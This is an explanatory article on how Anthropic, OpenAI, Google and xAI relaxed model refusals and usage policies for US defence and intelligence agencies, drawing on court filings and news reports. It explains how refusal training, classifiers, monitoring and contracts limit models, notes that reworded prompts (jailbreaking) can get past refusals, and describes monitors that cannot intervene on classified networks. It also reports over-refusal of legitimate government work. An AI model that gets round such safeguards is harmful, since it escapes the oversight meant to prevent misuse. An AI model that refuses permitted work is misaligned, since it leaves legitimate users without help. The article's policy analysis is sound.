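# Government versions of frontier AI models with fewer refusals and looser usage rules

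## How a developer limits what its model will do

A large language model is a program, trained on a vast quantity of text, that answers questions, writes software and analyses documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build some of the most capable models, restrict what the public may do with them. Since 2024, developers have relaxed some of those restrictions for US government agencies, especially in defence and intelligence. The same model, or a close variant, may therefore refuse a request from a member of the public but fulfil it for an intelligence analyst. Some people consider this prudent, since the analyst has a job to do and is accountable under the law, while others think it weakens safety.

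It is hard to judge between them without knowing exactly what a developer relaxes, because a model's limits come from several sources. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August 2026 in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025), describes three of these sources. The court presented its description as undisputed fact, so it does not depend on who finally wins. A federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case in September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

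The court described three layers of control: training that makes the model decline some requests, software that detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes blocks it, and a usage policy that binds the customer by contract. Control over who can access the model should count as a fourth.

One request shows how the four differ. Someone gives the model a batch of intercepted messages and asks it to summarise them and name the people in them. A stalker might ask for this in the same words as an analyst with full legal authority to hold the messages.

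### Training

After a model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further to encourage some kinds of answer and discourage others. Refusals, where the model declines to do what a user asks, come from this stage. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), so it remains even when the model runs on a computer with no connection to the developer. The model can also refuse requests that nobody thought to write a rule for.

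Training makes a model likely to refuse certain requests but does not guarantee that it will. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a model draws its responses from a probability distribution and does not follow predefined rules, so the same prompt entered twice may produce two different answers. A user who rewords a refused request may get it answered. Anthropic forbids such workarounds, known as jailbreaking, in its *Usage Policy*, which suggests that training does not always prevent them.

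Training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones, a problem known as over-refusal. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The district court found that Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

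The intercepted messages are a hard case for this layer because the model has only the text, which doesn't prove who is asking or how the messages were intercepted. Anyone can claim to work for an intelligence agency, so a model trained for the public may well refuse. Anthropic says that Claude Gov, its version for US national security customers, is less likely to refuse military and intelligence work.

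### Classifiers and monitoring

A classifier is a separate program that scores prompts or outputs for signs of harm and may block them. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Claude on its commercial service, and they can stop an answer that the model would otherwise have given. Its staff also monitor use and may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer they suspect of breaking the rules. Monitoring can catch misuse that the model would not refuse, because a hundred requests that each look harmless may look suspicious together. Developers call the set of technical safeguards around a model its safety stack.

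Classifiers sometimes block permitted requests and miss prohibited ones. Anthropic acknowledges that a block does not in itself indicate a violation, and the only fields it names in connection with real-time blocks are cybersecurity and the life sciences. A request to match names to intercepted messages falls in neither field, so on a commercial account it might go unblocked and be discovered only later, if monitoring detected it.

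The larger weakness is that somebody has to run the software and be able to act on what it finds. The district court found that a limited monitor on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but that Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The monitor would score the analyst's request without blocking it.

### The usage policy

A usage policy is a developer's contractual rules on what customers may do with its models. Because it is a contract, its rules can depend on facts that no classifier could find in the text, such as whose messages the model is given, who collected them and under what authority. It can also prohibit legal uses.

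Anthropic forbids its general customers to track people through their communications without consent, even by analysing data that someone has already collected, or to unmask people behind pseudonymous activity in order to surveil them. These rules bar a stalker from having the model analyse someone's messages. For governmental customers, the company reserves the right to tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. Such a contract term is called a usage-policy exception. One of Anthropic's exceptions permits the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, so a government analyst covered by it may ask the model to analyse messages collected that way. The analyst's contract would still forbid the request if the messages came from mass surveillance of Americans, because Anthropic kept its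 ban on that use in its terms for the Pentagon.

These measures have no effect until somebody discovers a breach. The district court called the policy for Pentagon work a "purely contractual limit", one that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The policy depends on the customer honoring the contract, or on someone inside the agency checking that it does.

### Access

Members of the public can't use Claude Gov. Anthropic limits access to people who operate in classified environments, according to the company's announcement as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security*, and the agency decides which of its staff get accounts. Developers also restrict access outside government. Anthropic, for example, reduces its blocking classifiers for security professionals who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program. These users are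 vetted, meaning that someone has checked their identity, employer and purpose beforehand, and this check partly replaces refusals and blocks.

Vetting checks the person in advance, not each request. A vetted analyst can still feed in a former spouse's messages, and anyone with a stolen login gets the same access as the vetted user. Claude Gov is less likely to refuse such requests, and the monitor cannot intervene. Even if the contract forbids the use, Anthropic will not learn of the breach unless somebody reports it.

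### Why a vendor cannot see into a classified network

A classified network is a government computer network for secret information, cut off from the public internet and usually from the vendor. The Pentagon grades the cloud services it uses by how sensitive the information they hold may be. *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), defines these grades, called Impact Levels. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, which users reach over the internet. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, and unclassified data from national security systems must be held at Level 5 or higher. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. For information classified above Secret, the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds.

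At Level 6, the provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to government work and keep it separate from everything else it runs, although DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the cloud and the systems engineers use to manage it form a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information. US citizens with security clearances operate Microsoft's version. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its own Secret-level cloud as air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet.

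Anthropic runs safeguards on commercial customers' prompts, but an analyst's prompt on a classified network may be secret, and it goes to a data centre operated by another company or the government. The district court found that Anthropic's part ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. After that, it cannot view prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. The company had told the federal appeals court much the same in April 2026, when it denied having any "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). It also cannot add a safeguard through a software update. The model stays as delivered until a newly trained one replaces it, and the cloud provider and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it.

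Even with a security clearance, a vendor can read an agency's prompts only if the agency allows it, by sharing its logs or letting the vendor's cleared staff read them on site. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the company still cannot see the prompts.

### Security approval, assurance and intended use

Before an agency can use a model in a government cloud, the service needs security approvals, whose names have misled many people. The Pentagon grants approval in two steps. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) examines the cloud service and grants a provisional authorization if it is secure enough to hold data at a given level. The official responsible for the specific system then accepts the risk of that use by granting an authorization to operate.

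FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for assessing cloud products, certifies that a product has completed a standard security assessment. Agencies can use that assessment in making their own decisions, but FedRAMP does not accept risk on their behalf or authorise anyone to operate a product. The certification used to be called a "FedRAMP authorization", but the programme changed the name because so many people took it to mean a blanket acceptance of risk across the government, as FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains. The programme has also replaced the old Low, Moderate and High grades with Classes A to D.

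Approvals like these cover whether outsiders could read or tamper with the information and whether the service stays available. A service could meet every such requirement and still host a model that attributes an intercepted message to the wrong person. Whether the model does that, and how often, is a matter of assurance, which means justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the analyst's request, the evidence would have to include how often the model misidentifies a speaker in the languages and slang of the actual messages, and someone other than the tester would have to be able to check the results. This evidence is needed even if the analyst is trusted, because an honest analyst can act on a wrong name.

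A model's intended use is the set of tasks, users and conditions for which its developer built and tested it, and a usage policy partly marks the limits of that use. Anthropic's users agree, in terms quoted by the district court, to avoid certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans to the Pentagon partly by arguing, based on Claude's training and testing, that it was not safe for either. If Amodei is right, lifting such a restriction also means using the model where nobody has yet shown that it is reliable.

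### Hosting, contract and model

News that a model is available to the government can mean a change in where the model runs, in the customer's contract, or in the model itself. Any one of these can change without the others.

Much of the news about government models concerns hosting approvals, which determine where a model may run and what data it may handle there. These approvals do not require the model to refuse less, and they do not loosen the customer's terms of use. OpenAI's GPT models received FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 approval in Amazon's government cloud in June 2026, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A year earlier, Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure OpenAI service was authorized for every level of US government classification, including Top Secret.

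If a contract's usage rules are loosened but the model isn't changed, the model can still refuse requests that the contract now permits. The CDC had a similar problem, because a model trained for the general public did not suit the agency's legitimate work.

To change the refusals themselves, the developer has to alter the model or supply a different one. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced models that "refuse less" when engaging with classified information, and in its complaint the company described a custom version that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for classified networks. This change tends to come with the other two, which is probably why people conflate them. Claude Gov has its own contract terms, and it can run in top secret environments, according to a person familiar with the product quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new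 Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

The district court's order confused Claude for Government, a product for ordinary agency work, with Claude Gov, whose models were built for classified intelligence work. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, announced an agreement to supply Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government to all three branches of government (GSA, 2025). The court described this as an agreement to deliver Claude Gov.

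## What Anthropic loosened for US agencies

Anthropic loosened its contracts with US agencies in June 2024, and about nine months later the Pentagon began using a model that refuses less. The contracts are not public. Outsiders know about them from the company's announcements, its March 2026 complaint against the Pentagon, and the district court's order in that case, which describes the Pentagon's terms as of January 2026. Anthropic began with an exception for one kind of intelligence work, and by early 2026 it was offering to allow nearly everything the law allows. The public documents give few details, though, and they don't establish what the Pentagon's terms were for some important uses, including weapons design.

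### The clause behind the exceptions

Anthropic's general usage policy restricts particular uses of Claude and does not bar soldiers or intelligence officers as such. Anthropic states in the policy that its prohibitions "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". A Pentagon office could therefore have Claude draft a leave policy on the same terms as any business, and would need an exception only for work that the policy forbids to everyone.

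One sentence in the policy allows such exceptions. It lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for "certain governmental customers" if "in Anthropic's judgment, the contractual use restrictions and applicable safeguards are adequate" against the harms the policy is meant to prevent. The sentence appears word for word in both the version that took effect on 6 June 2024 and the one that took effect on 12 November 2026.

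The condition requires that when Anthropic lifts a restriction, the remaining restrictions and safeguards be good enough to contain the harm. "Applicable safeguards" is undefined, so it could mean software, an agency's lawyers, or both. Anthropic alone decides whether the protections are sufficient, and the clause doesn't require it to consult an outside reviewer, publish its reasons, or disclose that an exception exists. On a classified network, Anthropic has to decide largely in advance because it can't see what happens afterwards.

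In principle, the clause also lets Anthropic lift any restriction in the policy for a government customer. The two bans that Anthropic later refused to give up therefore depend on the company's resolve and bargaining position, and future management could trade them away without changing the published policy.

### June 2024: foreign intelligence analysis

In the month that version of the policy took effect, Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models were available to US intelligence agencies through a marketplace run by Amazon's cloud business, and in Amazon's separate cloud for government. It also announced contractual exceptions that let "carefully selected" agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis".

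The company's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Few people would object to these uses, but the exception is not limited to them. Analysing an ally's trade position from intercepted cables would also be foreign intelligence analysis, if the agency had the legal authority.

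Foreign intelligence analysis needed an exception because the 2024 policy, although it did not mention such work, banned targeting or tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and the targets of foreign intelligence do not consent. Anthropic evidently thought the ban covered reading messages that somebody else had already intercepted, because it told the court in its 2026 complaint that the policy would not permit civilian users to analyse foreign intelligence, even if it had been lawfully collected. The 2024 wording left room to argue that this isn't tracking. The current policy removes the ambiguity by extending the ban to tracking people through data that someone has already collected.

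The exception was narrow. It covered foreign intelligence analysis but not collection, and it applied only to agencies that Anthropic chose and did not name. Anthropic said all its other restrictions remained, naming those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It later lifted at least one of these bans for the Pentagon and offered to lift most of another.

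The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's own scale, which sets safeguards according to how dangerous a model's capabilities could be, so the looser terms covered only models that the company considered relatively safe. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov a year later, it did not say whether this limit still held. If it has lapsed, the exceptions have widened in a second way, since a more capable model can do more with the same permission. Anthropic also committed in 2024 to regularly evaluating its government partnerships and their effects, but not to publishing the results.

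### Palantir, Amazon and a separate model

In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a company that supplies data-analysis software to defence and intelligence agencies. According to the complaint, such partnerships brought Claude into the classified systems of the Pentagon and other agencies. The work Anthropic describes there sounds fairly ordinary: processing complex data quickly, spotting trends, speeding up document review, and helping officials decide under time pressure. The complaint does not link the deal to any new permission. As far as the public record shows, the deal changed where and through whom agencies could run Claude, but not what they could do with it.

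The Pentagon reached Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. According to the district court, these "platform partners" agreed to the usage policy for Pentagon work. Anthropic made its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office only in July 2025. Under the two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, the two sides were to work out possible uses and eventually design a prototype.

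The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic made it public that June, announcing a set of custom models that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed. (A footnote in the complaint dates the announcement to June 2026, which can't be right, since Anthropic filed the complaint in March 2026.) The company suggested using the models for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment.

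One of the four changes Anthropic announced for Claude Gov loosened the models' limits. Under "improved handling of classified materials", Anthropic said that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The other three changes were gains in ability with no obvious connection to safety limits. Anthropic said the models understood intelligence and defence documents better, were more proficient in the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and were better at interpreting complex cybersecurity data.

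Anthropic did not explain why an ordinary model would refuse classified material. The reason is probably that a document stamped Secret looks like a leak when a member of the public pastes it in, so a cautious model might decline to summarise it. The same caution makes the model nearly useless to an analyst who works with such documents all day. If so, the change corrected an over-refusal, and it is hard to see who would object.

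Anthropic describes a broader change in paragraph 71 of the complaint. It says that it does not place the same restrictions on the military's use of Claude as on civilian customers' use, and that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests "that would be prohibited in the civilian context". Its examples are military operations, threat analysis and handling classified documents. Handling classified documents matches the June 2025 announcement, but "military operations" goes well beyond it. The phrase could cover both working out how much fuel a convoy needs and deciding which building to strike, and a request for either might contain no classified information.

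Anthropic wrote paragraph 71 for a lawsuit against a customer that had accused it of obstructing the military, so it had every reason to emphasise how accommodating it had been. But it was also making a factual statement to a court about its own product, so the description is probably accurate, though only a summary. Anthropic does not give a figure in either document for how much less Claude Gov refuses, or list the requests the model should still decline.

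The same paragraph mentions a "government-specific addendum" to the usage policy. The addendum permits the analysis of foreign intelligence. None of these documents establishes that Anthropic trained Claude Gov to match the addendum, so that the model answers what the contract permits and declines the rest. A model trained to refuse fewer requests about military operations in general may well help with an operation that the contract forbids, and Anthropic has no technical means of stopping it.

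Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in training, applies to its "mainline, general-access" models. It adds that some models built for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution", and that the company will keep evaluating how best to make such models meet the document's core objectives. The passage does not name Claude Gov, but a custom model that only national security staff can use is not a general-access one. Some of the constitution's commitments may well hold for Claude Gov, but a reader can't tell from the passage which ones.

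The product names are also easy to confuse. The district court mistakenly called the August 2025 offer Claude Gov instead of Claude for Government. Taken literally, that would put a model built to refuse less into Congress and the courts. Anthropic's *Claude for Government is now generally available* shows that the company still uses the civilian name for a separate product. The same confusion appears in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, where an Anthropic representative describes "ClaudeGov" as made specifically for the intelligence community, and the article adds that the service has FedRAMP's High authorization, an approval for unclassified work. A report that a civilian agency uses "Claude Gov" may therefore concern a model with ordinary refusals.

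### What the Pentagon's terms allowed by January 2026

By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work had "fewer restrictions than the commercial model's policy", according to the district court. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, as it had in 2024. It also permitted offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". The court introduced these with the word "including", so the list may not be complete.

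Offensive cyber operations, which involve breaking into someone else's computers to spy on or disrupt them, are the clearest case of a ban that Anthropic lifted. In June 2024 Anthropic had said that its ban on malicious cyber operations would still apply to agencies with exceptions. The word "malicious" arguably leaves some room for operations that the US government has authorised. The general policy leaves much less, because it forbids access to a system without authorisation, and its current wording requires authorisation from the system's owner, which a foreign army would not give.

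Agencies used this permission too. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists cyber operations among the "mission-critical" work for which the Pentagon and other national security agencies were using Claude, along with intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, and operational planning. The complaint includes "autonomously completing complex software engineering projects" for offensive and defensive cyber operations among Claude's defence applications. The company's objection to autonomous warfare therefore did not extend to autonomous work on the software for a cyberattack.

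Moving from intelligence analysis to collection is a bigger step in practice than it looks on paper. When Claude analyses intercepted messages, an official has already decided whom to monitor and under what authority. Collection means obtaining the material, and a model that helps with it may write the interception tool or sort through possible targets to suggest whom to monitor next. The court did not say which kinds of collection the terms allowed, so "certain" collection might include any of this work or none of it.

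The documents also don't show when Anthropic granted these permissions. The court described the terms as of January 2026, and Anthropic could have added cyber operations and collection at any point after June 2024, together or separately. The company announced its first exceptions publicly but seems to have made the later ones by contract alone, with the details emerging only once the two sides were in court.

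Meanwhile, Anthropic was making its rules for everyone else more detailed. It said its *Usage policy update* (2025) was meant to make the rules clearer, and it said much the same of most of the changes in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which also drew on misuse the company had observed in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations. A single line of the 2024 policy banned producing or designing weapons. The current policy also names software for targeting, fire control and engagement, and fitting weapons to drones.

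Since November 2026, general customers have also needed a qualified person who can watch and stop a drone or vehicle at any time if they let Claude steer it without a human approving its actions in places where people may be present. It is not public whether the Pentagon's terms ever contained a comparable rule for non-lethal machines.

The rules for police work, however, have loosened. In 2024 the general policy banned nearly all official law enforcement uses except back-office tasks and searches for missing persons. The current version bans specific uses, such as suggesting whom to arrest or monitoring people in an investigation, and expressly allows legal research and analysis by police and courts. For an agency like the FBI, which does both police and intelligence work, the general policy may now restrict some tasks less, while others may be possible only under an exception.

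The table compares the general policy in force since 12 November 2026 with the two sets of government terms. "Not public" means that neither Anthropic's statements nor the court's order shows whether the use was allowed.

| Use | General policy now | June 2024 exception | Pentagon terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Banned where it means tracking people without their consent, even through data already collected | Allowed for selected agencies, if legally authorised | Allowed |
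| Intelligence collection | Banned where it means tracking people without their consent or building tools to do so | Still banned | "Certain" collection allowed; which kinds is not public |
| Offensive cyber operations | Banned without the system owner's authorisation | Still banned, as "malicious cyber operations" | Allowed; any conditions are not public |
| Weapons design | Banned | Still banned | Not public |
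| Battlefield management | Banned | Still banned | Not public |
| Domestic surveillance | Banned where it means tracking people without their consent | Still banned | Mass surveillance of Americans banned; terms for narrower surveillance are not public |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned, along with other weapons | Still banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned; terms for partly autonomous weapons are not public |

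Battlefield management is the most awkward of the gaps. The term usually refers to software that shows commanders where forces are and helps them direct those forces, and the general policy lists it as an example of tracking people without their consent. Yet Amodei said Claude was already doing operational planning. Planning an operation and managing it while it happens overlap, and an officer who asks Claude to revise a plan as reports come in is arguably doing both. The public documents don't show whether the January 2026 terms allowed some battlefield management or the Pentagon had to maintain a fine distinction between planning and management under pressure.

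Anthropic also promised in 2024 to keep its bans on disinformation and censorship. The court's summary of the January 2026 terms does not mention either ban.

### The offer to keep two restrictions

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and to accept a term allowing the Pentagon and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Before the end of the year, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon extended the demand to all its present and future deployments of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

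The district court found that Anthropic was willing to eliminate most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December until early March without reaching agreement. The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon came before these exchanges ended.

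The January 2026 terms governed what the Pentagon could do with Claude. The offer shows how much Anthropic was willing to allow, but the public documents do not show that it ever took effect. On 26 February, Amodei did promise to keep the models available on "the expansive terms we have proposed" for as long as the Pentagon needed them.

Read literally, Anthropic's offer would have dropped every restriction except two bans. The Pentagon could then have used Claude to design weapons, manage a battlefield and help select targets, so long as a human remained involved and the law allowed it. The bans on disinformation and censorship would also have been dropped. The drafts may have been stricter than this, but they are not public. Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of some proposed guardrails on 15 January.

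On weapons, at least, the literal reading fits the company's public statements. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy", wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. According to an NBC News headline from that February, which Anthropic cites in its complaint, the company said the military could use its systems for missile defence.

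Anthropic's changing use of the word "exceptions" gives some idea of how far it loosened its rules for US agencies. In June 2024, the exceptions were the few things that selected agencies could do even though the general policy prohibited them. By March 2026, Anthropic was using "two narrow exceptions" to mean the two things that the Pentagon could not do.

Anthropic says in its complaint that its usage policy has "by its terms" always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and the mass surveillance of Americans. That is true in effect, but the 2024 policy mentions neither. It banned designing weapons of any kind and tracking anyone without consent, which covered both uses and much else. The narrower bans became necessary only once Anthropic was ready to relax the broader ones for the Pentagon. This replaced a rule that had protected everyone from surveillance with one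 that protects only Americans, and only from mass surveillance.

The scope of these two bans is uncertain because documents word them differently. The court refers to the mass surveillance of "Americans", Amodei to "mass domestic surveillance", and the complaint at one point to surveilling "U.S. persons at scale". In American intelligence law, "US person" includes permanent residents as well as citizens, while "domestic" could cover a foreign student in Ohio but not an American living in Berlin. It is also unclear how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass". Amodei supports using AI for counterintelligence, which sometimes means investigating Americans, so the ban presumably allows surveillance in some individual cases.

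The weapons ban has a similar problem. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without any human in the loop. A weapon would fall outside that definition if an officer spent two seconds approving each strike the model recommended, though most people would hesitate to call that oversight.

In at least one case, the surveillance ban clearly restricts more than the law does. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could automatically combine them into a full picture of a person's life, and do so for millions of people. Amodei objects that current law may permit this. The terms Anthropic proposed would prevent the Pentagon from using Claude for it, while "any lawful use" would allow it wherever the law did.

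## What OpenAI, Google and other developers agreed to

OpenAI, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) accepted the term that Anthropic refused, which lets the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose, even on classified networks. Their agreements differ mainly on technical safeguards. OpenAI says it kept control of its safeguards, Google reportedly agreed to adjust its own when the government asks, and xAI's arrangements are mostly unknown. It is harder to tell whether any of the three supplied a model that refuses less, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, because the evidence consists of conflicting news reports and a contract document that OpenAI says it never agreed to.

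### OpenAI's early policy and government products

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 10 January 2024, when the company dropped the phrase in a general rewrite without drawing attention to it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new policy still prohibited users from harming others, for example by developing or using weapons. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted to allow some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

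This changed only the contract layer. An army supply office could apparently now use ChatGPT to draft procurement orders, but using it to design missiles was still banned. Felix declined to say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording would allow OpenAI to support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, while claiming no involvement with weapons.

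TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* recounts that OpenAI employees have revealed the Pentagon was already using the company's models in 2023, despite OpenAI's old ban. The Pentagon got access through Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's technology and offered it on its Azure cloud under different policies. A usage policy binds only the customers who agree to it, so a reseller with its own licence and terms can serve a customer the developer has barred.

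ChatGPT Gov, OpenAI's first product made for government agencies, differs from ordinary ChatGPT mainly in where it is hosted. Agencies run it in their own part of Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI tells them that its usage policies still apply.

In June 2025 OpenAI grouped its public-sector work under the name OpenAI for Government and began offering "custom models for national security" on "a limited basis" (OpenAI, 2025). It did not explain what was custom about them, so the phrase could mean models with extra training on defence documents or models that refuse less, like Claude Gov.

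The first contract under the name OpenAI for Government was a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, although the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. OpenAI's examples of possible uses were improving health care for service members, examining purchasing data and defending against cyberattacks. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's usage policy applied to the whole project and prohibited developing or using weapons.

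*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes contract papers in which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed in 2025 to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", including for warfighting. All four contracts listed autonomous systems among the areas where the companies would refine their models with the Pentagon. The contracts did not necessarily breach OpenAI's weapons ban, since a prototype can help a headquarters plan without controlling a weapon, but they show the ambiguity Suchman had described.

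### ChatGPT on the Pentagon's unclassified platform

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI agreed to join in February 2026, and its version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August alongside xAI's Grok, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

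Reports differ on what OpenAI relaxed for its Pentagon deal. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, wrote that the company accepted the "all lawful uses" clause but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, so it might still refuse some requests. Jeans and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that OpenAI agreed to remove many of its typical user restrictions, though some guardrails would remain. A week later, Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI were all lifting "their ordinary safeguards" on unclassified systems.

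The first two accounts are compatible if "user restrictions" means the rules in the contract, in which case OpenAI waived its rules without changing the model. The Axios account is hard to reconcile with this unless its reporters also meant contractual safeguards. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), its announcement, promised a "custom version" with safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses", which could describe either arrangement.

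The evidence that Google and xAI made technical changes is somewhat better. Albergotti reported that both had removed some "model-level restrictions", which agrees with the Axios account. Neither report identifies a request that Gemini or Grok used to refuse and now fulfils.

These differences may have had little effect on GenAI.mil. One person told Axios that people would use the unclassified tools to make PowerPoint slides faster, not to develop autonomous weapons. The clause matters more on classified networks, where the military plans operations and analyses intelligence.

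### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes excerpts from the contract and defends the deal. OpenAI chose the excerpts, and clauses elsewhere in the contract could qualify them. The only other public text is the heavily redacted contract paperwork that The Intercept later obtained through a lawsuit.

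The company announced three red lines. The Pentagon may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Anthropic insisted on bans similar to the first two, but not the third.

The contract clauses are narrower than the red lines. They let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and mostly refer to rules that already bind it. The weapons clause, for example, bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and no law forbids it to use lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026) pointed out in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*. Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions covers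 only those that already require a human's approval.

OpenAI said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so the Pentagon could not widen its permissions by rewriting a policy. However, the published excerpts specify a dated version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (25 January 2023). They cite the surveillance laws by name and year of enactment, which would not ordinarily exclude later amendments, though other parts of the contract may do so.

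OpenAI relies at least as much on how it supplies the models:

- The models run only in the cloud, and not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field such as those aboard a drone.
- OpenAI runs its own safety stack, has full discretion over it, and can update the classifiers.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.
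- OpenAI does not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training.
- OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms.

If this account is accurate, OpenAI loosened the contract but kept its technical safeguards. The fourth promise doesn't show whether OpenAI changed what the model refuses, because a model can have had safety training and still refuse less than the public version.

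The cloud-only rule also restricts less than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which is plausible for a drone that must fly without a data link. But a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to weapons elsewhere, and only the contract and the safety stack could prevent that.

The paperwork obtained by The Intercept confirms that OpenAI's engineers will work closely with the military. An amendment dated 27 February allows the company to send them to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. The amendment also contains a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted entirely. That section might show how much authority OpenAI has over its safeguards in practice.

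### The March amendment

The surveillance terms drew the most criticism. The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) explained that this prohibition did not cover personal data the government can buy, which Dario Amodei had not wanted Claude to analyse in bulk.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract. Altman told employees that the company had been wrong to rush the deal out and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI published additional contract terms, which the parties had not yet formally signed when Axios reported them. Under these terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon understands this to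 prohibit deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal information.

The amendment was an improvement because it bars a use that the law may permit. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for incidental surveillance, in which analysts studying a foreign target collect Americans' data as well. The restriction also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it forbids nothing the law allows, though the specific mention of purchased data would count against that reading.

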